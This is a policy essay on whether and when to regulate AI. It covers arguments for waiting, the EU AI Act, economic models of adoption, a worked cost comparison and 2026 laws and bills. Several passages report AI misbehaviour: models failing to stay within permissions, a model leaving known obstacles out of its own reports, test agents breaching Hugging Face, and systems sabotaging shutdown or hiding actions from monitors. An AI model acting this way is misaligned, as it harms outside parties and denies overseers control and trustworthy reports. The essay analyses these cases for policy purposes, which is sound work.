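The economist Robin Hanson made this argument in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, published on Overcoming Bias in 2022. He starts from a scenario in which AI resembles earlier broad technologies such as energy and transport. Many competing firms sell systems of similar ability, the systems improve gradually, and people mostly deal with problems as they appear. Competition limits the harm any one system can do, just as it now limits the harm employers and landlords can do. If an AI system that schedules taxis stopped sending them to passengers, the taxi firm would quickly notice and replace it.

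Hanson reasons the same way about losing control of AI. Managers sometimes stop obeying a firm's owners, and armies sometimes stop obeying governments, but existing safeguards usually work. He sees little reason for one firm to worry about another's loss of control, except with things like cars and planes, where liability insurance can compensate bystanders. He also doubts that anyone can design good controls before seeing in detail how AI does the tasks where control matters. If people invest money now instead of spending it on analysis, it will pay for more analysis later.

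The savings argument depends on the length of the wait. At a return of 5% a year, $1 million grows to about $2.65 million in 20 years but only $1.1 million in two. The breach of Hugging Face also weakens the point about bystanders, because that company had no part in OpenAI's test.

Hanson's main assumption is that AI progress will not be "lumpy", meaning it will not come in a few huge jumps. He argues that jumps in small fields average out across a field as broad as mental work. METR's figures show fairly steady exponential growth, which is consistent with this. But steady growth can still be too fast for a legislature to keep up with, and Hanson's scenario assumes that abilities do not improve faster than customers can use them. In 2025, OpenAI described the gap between ability and use as immense. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson accepted that early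 action could be worthwhile in exceptional cases and said the debate was mostly about whether AI is such a case.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, turns the preference for waiting into a legal default that he calls permissionless innovation. *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything?* (Technology Liberation Front, 2017) defines this as generally leaving people free to experiment with new technologies, and letting governments address any problems later, unless someone makes a "compelling case" that an invention will cause serious harm. Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation* (Mercatus Center) contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which he describes as restricting an innovation until its developers prove that it will cause no harm. His default therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology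 rather than on its developers.

In an interview with the Manhattan Institute, Thierer gave a drug with dangerous side effects as an example of a compelling case. The example partly undermines his default, because drug companies discover many side effects in trials that the law requires before sale. If nobody has to look for serious harm, there may be no compelling case until people have been hurt.

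Thierer's proposals for AI allow some precaution. In testimony for the congressional hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer (2025) contrasted a European habit of regulating first with an American habit of trying things first. He argued that states can already punish harmful uses of AI under general laws on consumer protection, discrimination and data security. But he also wanted a federal standards agency to oversee the safety of the most advanced models, and he said Congress could consider light transparency or liability rules.

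Critics also doubt that anyone can foresee a technology's effects well enough to write good rules. Seth Lazar, who defends anticipation in a limited form, objects to forecasts that derive social effects from the technology alone. Some writers predicted that the internet would trap people in political echo chambers, and others that targeted advertising would let companies control people's behaviour. Later research found that the echo chamber account was far too simple and that targeted advertising has modest effects, if any. These writers had assumed that what the technology could do would happen once people used it.

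Forecasters can also look wrong because people listened to them. Algorithms that help make decisions about people have discriminated less than early research might have led readers to fear. Lazar gives much of the credit to the researchers who exposed the problem, proposed remedies and argued against using the worst systems. An observer needs to know how people responded to a prediction before calling it a false alarm.

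### Four costs of an early rule

An early rule may address the wrong risks. A legislature worried about AI in 2019 might have written detailed standards for facial recognition and credit scoring that barely applied to general assistants. Companies would have paid to comply while the public remained exposed to the risks from those assistants. Legislators might also have believed they had dealt with AI and moved on.

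The public may also lose useful products. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo, which found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Patents are an imperfect measure of what patients lost, but the size of the fall suggests that even the prospect of stricter law can discourage research. The finding also weakens the case for preferring courts to regulators, since it suggests that liability can discourage innovation too.

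Regulating too early can stop people from starting projects, and nobody can count the projects lost this way. Sarma and colleagues warn that such losses are diffuse and delayed, so policymakers may give them less weight than a vivid accident. They also warn that poorly designed rules could cripple defensive uses of AI, for example by preventing a hospital from using a model to search its own network for weaknesses. Thierer blames regulation for Europe's weak digital economy, but Europe also has less venture capital than America and many separate national markets, so comparing the two cannot establish how much of the difference regulation caused.

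Rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors. Thierer quotes the remark that "paperwork favors the powerful". If complying with a law costs $2 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $5 million spends 40%. Legislators can exempt small firms, but the exemption could also cover a small team that publishes a dangerous model. Sarma and colleagues worry particularly that barriers to open-source development could leave a few leading companies with more power.

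Finally, a bad rule may be hard to repeal. *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI*, from Faster, Please!, gives the example of America's National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970. By that account, it was obvious almost from the start that the law would slow the economy, but serious attempts at reform came only recently. Laws can become entrenched much as technologies do. Firms hire compliance staff, consultants sell advice, and companies that have already paid to comply have less reason to want their competitors freed from the rule.

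Not every law becomes entrenched so quickly. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and voted the next year to delay it. Thierer treats the delay as evidence that the law was a mistake, but the delay also shows that legislators can reconsider a law before companies bear its full cost.

### The EU AI Act as a test

The European Commission published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems mainly by intended use. Software for purposes such as recruitment, law enforcement and running critical infrastructure counted as high-risk, and its providers would have to meet requirements including data quality, documentation and human oversight.

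This approach works for a program designed to rank job applicants but works badly for a language model, which can rank applicants and also write a wedding speech. The draft had no category for general-purpose models. Other parts of it suited the new systems better, since it already required providers to make clear to people that they were dealing with an AI system, and anyone who made deepfakes with AI to disclose it.

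EU governments began to discuss general-purpose systems in late 2021, and the European Parliament added duties for the models behind them in June 2023. Negotiators agreed on separate rules for general-purpose models that December. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties for those models began to apply a year later.

The duties for high-risk systems have taken longer to come into force. The first group was due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, and moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

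One reading is that this was a failure of foresight. The Commission drafted a law about the uses of AI just before systems with no fixed use became the most important ones. Legislators then set deadlines that depended on unfinished standards. A careful company would have spent money preparing for August 2026, while one that gambled on a delay would have saved it. Job applicants whom AI systems reject unfairly will have waited more than six and a half years for the protection promised in the draft. Ojanen and colleagues note that the EU designed its digital laws to be "future-proof", and think the Omnibus suggests that this is already wavering.

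The other reading is that legislators could amend the law and did so. They added the missing category before adopting the Act and postponed the high-risk duties before those duties took effect. In the 2026 amendment, they also introduced bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, in response to a harm that had become much more visible since 2021.

The flawed draft may have saved time. The EU took a little over 39 months to get from the draft to a law in force. If it had published its draft on the day of ChatGPT's release and moved at the same pace, the Act would have entered into force in March 2026 instead of August 2024. This may overstate the benefit, since legislators who started after ChatGPT might have worked faster and would have had fewer compromises to reopen.

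On the evidence so far, the AI Act was clearly an early rule with the wrong target, though legislators corrected the target before the law applied. Revising it was also fairly quick, as the postponement took about eight months from proposal to law. That speed is not entirely reassuring. Ojanen and colleagues describe the Omnibus as deregulatory and connect it to geopolitical competition, so legislators may have been responding to political pressure as much as to new knowledge about AI. Nobody can yet measure how many products the high-risk duties will keep off the market or how much they will help large firms, because the duties have not begun.

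### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice legislators face while AI systems change faster than research on their risks. Governments that act on early evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, people may suffer serious harm first, and some measures may no longer be possible. This resembles the Collingridge dilemma but puts more emphasis on how strong the evidence should be before a government acts.

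Waiting for evidence can favour one side, even though it sounds neutral. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect certain kinds of risk. A new kind of harm has no track record, and some harms are hard to measure. Developers also hold much of the relevant information. The Australian agency that ran the Medicare portal, for example, could not have reported a breach it did not know about.

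Casper and colleagues also point to the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. This history is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence and whether they are helping to collect it. It does not show that the evidence on AI is already sufficient. Critics can sincerely want better evidence, and sometimes that evidence will support them.

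Their proposed solution is for the first rules to produce evidence. They list 15 regulatory goals, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, which a government can pursue before it knows which harms are most serious. But reports take time to write, and Thierer objects specifically to compulsory audits and impact assessments at state level. A duty to report every minor fault could also overwhelm a small regulator, so even these rules need some judgement about what to look for.

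### Two economic models of learning

Economists have tried to work out how fast a society should adopt a technology while it is still learning about its dangers. They ask whether people should wait to use the technology, whereas Hanson and Thierer want governments to wait to regulate it.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If it happens, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Society starts with a belief μ₀ that the technology is of the dangerous kind, in which case the disaster arrives at an average rate λ per year. After *t* years without one, the belief has fallen to

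μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀)

In their illustration, μ₀ is 20% and λ is 5% a year. The belief falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. A sector should switch once the gain from doing so exceeds the expected loss:

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

This is their condition simplified to the case where the two technologies are equally productive at equal quality. Q_N and Q_O are a sector's output with the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and ρ is society's discount rate. The chance that a sector cannot switch back is η, and δ is the damage as a multiple of the sector's output. The left side is what the sector gains now. The right side is the chance of being trapped by a disaster, multiplied by the output the old technology would have produced and the net damage from the new one.

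Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the sectors that adopt the new technology would be unable to switch back, and that the damage ranges from one to five times output. They also assume that the old technology grows by 2% a year and that the discount rate is 4%. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, society should take about 40 years to adopt it everywhere, and by their formula only about 3% of sectors should be using it after 20 years. If it grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

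People should be slower to adopt a better technology because its damage grows with its power. At a 4% discount rate, a permanent annual loss is worth about 71 times its current size if growth is 2.6% (1 / (4% − 2.6%)), and 500 times if growth is 3.8%. The result therefore depends heavily on small differences between growth and discount rates that nobody knows accurately. Where the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

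In the model, firms also adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman consider taxing its use and temporarily banning it in the sectors where it could do the most harm. They think their results support the EU's approach of treating high-risk uses differently, provided that governments update the rules as they learn. But they urge caution in interpreting their conclusions, and accept that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

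Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objects to one assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, that society learns about the danger as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning". It suits drugs and building materials, which researchers can test before sale, but is less suited to AI when the harm depends on how people respond. A trial might show, for instance, that a chatbot makes it harder to assess students' work, but not how teachers and students will adapt over several years.

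In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm rises with use. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, with a 30% chance that it also causes damage of 50 in each. Using AI everywhere in the first period has an expected value of 10 − 15 = −5, so a government that could learn nothing from it would refuse. But full use reveals whether AI is harmful, and the government can then continue only if it is not. The second period is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3, where 0.7 is the chance that AI is harmless and 0.9 is a discount for the delay. The total is +1.3, so the experiment is worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first period.

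That conclusion reverses if the government cannot stop. Full use then has an expected value of −5 − 4.5 = −9.5, and the best choice is not to use AI at all. If the chance of harm is lower, a partial trial can be best. A 21% chance is still slightly too high to justify adoption if nothing can be learned from it, but with learning, the best choice in the model is to introduce AI to about 47% of the economy and watch what happens.

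The table shows how Gans thinks the chance to learn should change early adoption. An optimist is someone who would adopt the technology even without learning more, and a pessimist would not.

| How people learn of the harm | If they can stop using the technology | If they cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists do not change |

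In both models, irreversibility is a reason for an optimist to be cautious, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that future work should examine learning through use. Which model fits better depends on the harm. People can learn about over-reliance and the effects on jobs mainly by watching firms use AI. They can learn about hacking ability in tests, but the breach of Hugging Face showed that a laboratory test can itself do damage, and neither model accounts for this.

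In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Project Syndicate, May 2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. A legislature could apply this advice to the hypothetical office system by letting one public agency try it before the others. The advice does not help with published model weights, because nobody can recall them after release.

### A worked comparison of early and late rules

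In a simple example with invented numbers, a new kind of AI system has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, with a loss of 1,000. An early rule costs 20, including any benefits the public loses, and prevents 40% of the loss. A later rule also costs 20 but prevents 80% because it is better informed. The legislature adopts the later rule only if the harm appears, and a share *s* of the loss would occur before that rule starts to work.

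With no rule at all, the expected loss is 10% of 1,000, or 100. The legislature has three other options:

- A fixed early rule, which the legislature never changes, costs 20 and leaves 60% of the expected loss, for a total of 80.
- Waiting has an expected cost of 22 + 80*s*. There is a 10% chance of paying 20 for the later rule, which adds 2. The public also bears all of the loss that falls before the rule works and 20% of the rest.
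- An early rule that the legislature later improves at no extra cost has an expected cost of 40 + 40*s*. The legislature pays 20 at the start, the early rule prevents 40% of the first part of the loss, and the improved rule prevents 80% of the rest.

| Share of loss before the later rule works (*s*) | Fixed early rule | Waiting | Early rule, later improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 22 | 40 |
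| 0.25 | 80 | 42 | 50 |
| 0.45 | 80 | 58 | 58 |
| 0.725 | 80 | 80 | 69 |
| 1 | 80 | 102 | 80 |

Waiting is best when *s* is below 0.45. If the only alternative is a fixed early rule, waiting is better until *s* reaches 0.725. A legislature that expects it won't be able to revise its rules should therefore be much more willing to wait.

The example also shows what the disagreement depends on. If the chance of harm is *p*, the loss is *H*, the early rule costs *c* and prevents a fraction *e*, and the later rule costs *k*, then waiting beats an early rule that the legislature later improves when

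s < (c − pk) / (e × p × H)

This formula omits the later rule's effectiveness because the legislature ends up with that rule either way. The early rule is worth having only if it prevents enough harm in the meantime. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Waiting is best when *s* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.45 |
| Chance of harm is 5% | 0.95 |
| Chance of harm is 20% | 0.20 |
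| Early rule costs 10 | 0.20 |
| Early rule costs 40 | 0.95 |
| Early rule prevents only 10% of the loss | 1 (waiting is always best) |

Each of the four costs of early regulation affects the calculation. A rule with the wrong target prevents less harm, which lowers *e*. Lost benefits and protection for large firms raise *c*. A rule that is hard to repeal is more likely to stay fixed. Suppose *s* is 0.5, so waiting costs 62 and an early rule that the legislature improves costs 60. If there is more than a 10% chance that the legislature will never improve the rule, waiting is better.

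Anything that spreads harm quickly, hides it or makes it permanent raises *s*, and publishing a model's weights can push *s* close to 1. If the invented office system would cause losses evenly spread over ten years, and the committee needs two years to write a rule after the harm begins, *s* is 0.2 and waiting is best. If developers replace the system after three years and most of the losses fall in that time, *s* is about 0.67, and an early rule that the committee can revise is better.

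A legislature can also reduce *s* without making an early rule. Suppose that *s* is 0.6, so waiting costs 70 and an early rule that can be improved costs 64. If the legislature instead spends 5 on training inspectors and collecting reports, and this halves *s* to 0.3, waiting costs 46. The total is then 51, which is less than either of the other choices. This saving depends on the staff halving the delay, which is unlikely if the law gives them no power to demand information.

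In these sums, a 10% chance of losing 1,000 counts as no worse than a certain loss of 100. A society that could not recover from the larger loss should be willing to give up more than 100 to prevent it. The example also uses one figure for each quantity, although experts disagree about most of them. A legislature can't decide what to do from the example alone, but two people who disagree can use it to find which number they disagree about.

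### Whether preparing for short timelines is cheap

Supporters of early action often say that governments should plan for advanced AI to arrive soon, because preparing too early does much less harm than preparing too late. Sarma and colleagues write that if AI that can transform the economy arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. They add that if governments prepare and it arrives in 2050 instead, governments will have bought testing equipment, expertise and monitoring somewhat early, but these will have been useful anyway.

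The opposing argument is that money spent on a speculative danger cannot be spent on present problems, and that even a very unlikely catastrophe can seem to justify almost any precaution. In the worked example, there is a nine in ten chance that the harm never appears. In that case, a legislature that trained inspectors would have spent 5 on a danger that never arrived, and one that adopted the early rule would have spent 20. Spending 5 is easy to defend, but 20 separate precautions at 5 each would cost 100, as much as the expected loss they were meant to prevent.

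The case for governing before deployment is more convincing for staff and testing capacity than for detailed restrictions. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to say openly when a policy makes sense only if AI arrives soon, and to time each policy according to the danger it addresses. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so they would base security rules on the shorter plausible timelines and on what tests show a model can do.

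Governments can wait longer for evidence before setting economic policy, because they can observe job losses and wages and respond to them. But Sarma and colleagues note that better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years of legislative and administrative work. A government that waits for mass job losses before starting would leave people without help when they most need it. They also acknowledge that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready in time.

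## Rules that apply before release and how they can be revised

Hiring trained inspectors is easy to defend as a precaution because they can apply whatever rule turns out to be needed. Some binding rules have a similar advantage. They specify who must examine an AI system, at what stage, and what happens if the examiners find a danger, but they leave open whether any particular system is dangerous. A legislature can pass such a rule early without predicting what AI systems will be able to do in 2028.

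### If-then commitments

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Holden Karnofsky, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024) describes commitments that require a developer to delay deployment, and if necessary development, if testing shows that a model has a named capability before the safeguards are ready. The delay lasts until they are. In one example, the capability is guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the safeguard is making sure that customers can't easily get that help from the model.

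OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is a recent example. At the Critical level in the company's safety policy, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company first concluded that Astra might be at this level, then gathered more evidence and decided that it was. That decision made stronger safeguards mandatory.

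A commitment that applies "if tests find the capability" does not cover inconclusive results. During the period of doubt, OpenAI acted cautiously and held back work on Astra that did not meet a higher security standard. A law would have to specify what happens when results are unclear, because a developer in a hurry will be tempted to treat them as a pass.

An if-then commitment can apply at any stage where the developer tests, including training and internal use. But a near-average system with no extreme capability would not trigger the usual commitments. The invented office system could send thousands of payments to the wrong accounts without coming close to a threshold for hacking or weapons. A legislature could write an if-then rule for that kind of harm too, such as requiring the seller to restore human checks if more than one payment in 10,000 goes to the wrong account. That rate could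 not be measured reliably until customers were using the system, so the rule could be in force before release but would be triggered only afterwards.

### Voluntary commitments in 2026

A company can change an if-then commitment that it made voluntarily. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This condition could therefore rule out a pause much of the time.

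Companies nevertheless held models back later that year. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

About seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and its safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on the same day. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. However, the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work. OpenAI had kept an unreliable model from the public, but the model it released instead did not behave clearly better than the one already on sale.

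Anthropic intervened at an earlier stage. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation and describes what Anthropic has done voluntarily. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company postponed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improved its classifiers, which are programs that detect misuse, and it limited internal use of one model until it had done more testing.

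Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continued, and he expected them to make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

These decisions show that companies will sometimes give up time for safety, but nobody outside the companies could have required them to. The delay also lacks the clear trigger of an if-then commitment, because Anthropic can extend it if it is not satisfied with its own progress by January. The announcement seems to have cost Anthropic little at first. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. Investors might react differently to a delay that let a rival overtake Anthropic.

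In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to industry self-regulation. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In his second essay, Amodei accepts part of this objection, since he calls for legislation and rejects self-regulation as a complete solution.

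Voluntary measures can still serve as trials for later laws. Amodei wants companies to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised independent evaluators the same access as employees. Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have not received full access, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A legislature that wants evaluators inside companies therefore needs to specify what the evaluators may see.

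### Disclosure, incident reports and audits

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state, and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

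Under SB 53, a developer writes and publishes its own safety framework, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework. The law sets no standard for how safe a model must be. Companies can therefore improve their methods without waiting for the legislature to amend the law, but they can also write frameworks that are easy to obey. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote one document to comply with SB 53 and keeps its own safety policy alongside it. He doubts that a law can specify a risk report that a determined company could not game.

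Independent audits are a partial answer. An auditor checks whether the company did what it claims, rather than testing what a model can do. Before the hacking tests of July 2026, for example, an auditor could have asked who had confirmed that the environment was sealed, without knowing whether a model could escape. Illinois will require audits from 2028 under SB 315. Amodei also wants audited risk assessments, but Zvi asks who would choose the auditors and decide what counts as good enough.

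Whether laws of this kind apply usually depends on a developer's size rather than on what its model can do. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If the office system runs on a model that large, the model's developer must publish its framework even though the system has no extreme ability. If the company trained its own smaller model, SB 53 does not apply.

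Even a covered developer would not have to report most of the office system's mistakes. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Thousands of misdirected payments would fall well short of those thresholds, so the committee would need a separate reporting rule for ordinary harm.

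### Government review before release

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told US agencies to develop a voluntary review framework under which companies can give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reports that the order explicitly rules out using this framework for mandatory licensing.

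Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model.

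If the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. This protects companies from an agency that never answers, but it also lets an overworked agency approve models by default. The opposite rule, under which nobody can release a model without an answer, would let the same agency hold up harmless models indefinitely. The bill's rule is reasonable only if the NSA has enough staff to finish most reviews on time.

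*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a stronger power that Senate negotiators have considered. Their draft would require developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block unsafe ones. A developer could challenge the decision in federal court. As of September, the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

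The EU does not require approval before release, but the European Commission can intervene at any point afterwards. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and ask its provider to restrict or withdraw it. Providers that refuse face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ FLOP of training, so the Commission can learn about a powerful model while it is still in training.

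If the office system ran on a covered model, the American bill would make that model wait up to 60 days for tests of hacking and weapons ability, but nobody would check whether the system paid the right suppliers. The EU's basic documentation duties would apply to a general-purpose model even if it had no dangerous ability. From December 2027, the EU would also class the system as high-risk if a public agency used it to decide benefit claims. Even then, the provider would usually assess its own system, so the committee would still have to decide whether to require an outside test.

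Neither the American bill nor the executive order covers a model that a company keeps for itself, but Amodei's proposal does. According to Mathur, it would require companies to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block either step.

### Laws and bills in December 2026

| Rule | Stage it reaches | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Training and release | Being a general-purpose model; extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
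| California SB 53 | Internal use and release | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties need $500 million in revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Mainly release, plus incidents | Being a large frontier developer | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's safety practices | Scheduled audits | Signed 6 July 2026; audits from 2028 |
| US executive order | Before release to trusted partners | The developer volunteers | Signed 2 June 2026 |
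| American AI Security Act | Before first release or a substantially changed one | Being a covered model, as regulations will define it | Introduced 10 November 2026; in House committees |
| FRONTIER Act | Development, internal use and release | Being a frontier developer; orders need an imminent catastrophic risk | In the House; a sponsor is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | After the system is on offer to outsiders | $100 million of computing and $500 million in revenue; orders need a covered incident | Introduced 23 July 2026; in a House committee |

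The three bills at the bottom will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes them first or members reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and seem eager to act on AI. But *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain, because Republicans still hold the presidency.

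Some other proposals would settle the question much earlier. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would forbid the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until the government had set up a safety agency. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that current systems already have this ability, so the Act's scope would depend heavily on how many criteria a system had to meet.

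### The AI Kill Switch Act and the breach of Hugging Face

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that they would also need to be able to take smaller steps, such as blocking certain users, reducing a system's computing power or disabling one capability.

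The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". Examples include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. Unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage would also count. Any order would have to be proportionate, and the company would carry it out itself.

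The bill might not have applied to the breach that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, which excludes the research model behind most of the activity at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, so it might have qualified if it met the two financial criteria. But the version tested lacked some safeguards, and a lawyer could dispute whether that version was the product being sold.

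A covered incident must also take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The breach began in a structured test, which suggests that the bill would exclude it. But one could say that the agents left the test when they reached the public internet, and that Hugging Face's servers were never part of it. The phrase supports either reading, so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

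Even on the broader reading, an order would probably have come too late. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, so a report could have reached the department as late as 4 August. Even if the 15 days had begun with the alarm of 27 June, when staff decided that nobody needed to stop the test, the report could have arrived as late as 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

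In early July, OpenAI could already have switched off its own agents, but it did not understand what they were doing. A power to order a shutdown does not provide that understanding. The power would be more useful against a company that knew about the danger and refused to act.

The exclusion for testing has a sensible purpose. Developers deliberately test whether a model will sabotage a shutdown command, and without the exclusion, every time a model did so in a simulation could become a federal incident. The sponsors could keep that protection by excluding only tests that affect nobody outside the test environment. They would also have to extend the bill to systems that companies use only internally.

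The FRONTIER Act comes closer to this. Crowell & Moring reports that the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development or internal use as well as its deployment. But the secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a break-in that copied four private code repositories would probably not qualify. The bill's requirements for audits and incident reports might have helped more, because they do not depend on an emergency.

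Critics of the Kill Switch Act doubt that the government would use the power well. Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who decides, what gets shut off and when that is justified. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer predicts that officials are far more likely to misuse the power than to stop an intrusion with it. He also warns of "a false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to be safer. The proportionality requirement answers part of the first concern, but the risk of a false baseline applies to any minimum standard. Whether that risk outweighs the benefit of a standard depends on how much the weakest companies would do without a law.

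Unlike most of the other rules, this one could reach a near-average system because of the damage it causes. Suppose the office system took more than $100 million of computing to train, and 20,000 firms each pay $25,000 a year for it, which brings its maker $500 million. If a faulty update sent $5,000 of each firm's money to the wrong account, the total would be $100 million, and the system would meet the threshold without any unusual ability. A full shutdown would then leave 20,000 firms unable to send invoices. According to Anadolu, the bill could require developers to move such customers to a backup or an earlier version, which would help as long as the earlier version did not have the same fault.

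### Revising the rules on a schedule

In the worked comparison of early and late rules, waiting sometimes became the better choice once there was more than a 10% chance that the legislature would never improve its early rule. A timetable for revision can lower that chance. The review happens on a set date, whether or not there has been an accident, and can cover rules for any stage of a system's life.

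The strongest way to make a law revisable is a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The law's supporters must then show that it works, but a useful law can lapse because the legislature is busy or divided. Companies may also delay complying with a law they expect to expire. A weaker option is to require officials to review the law and recommend changes. For example, from 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to update SB 53's definitions. The legislature can ignore the advice, but it will have been told about the problem.

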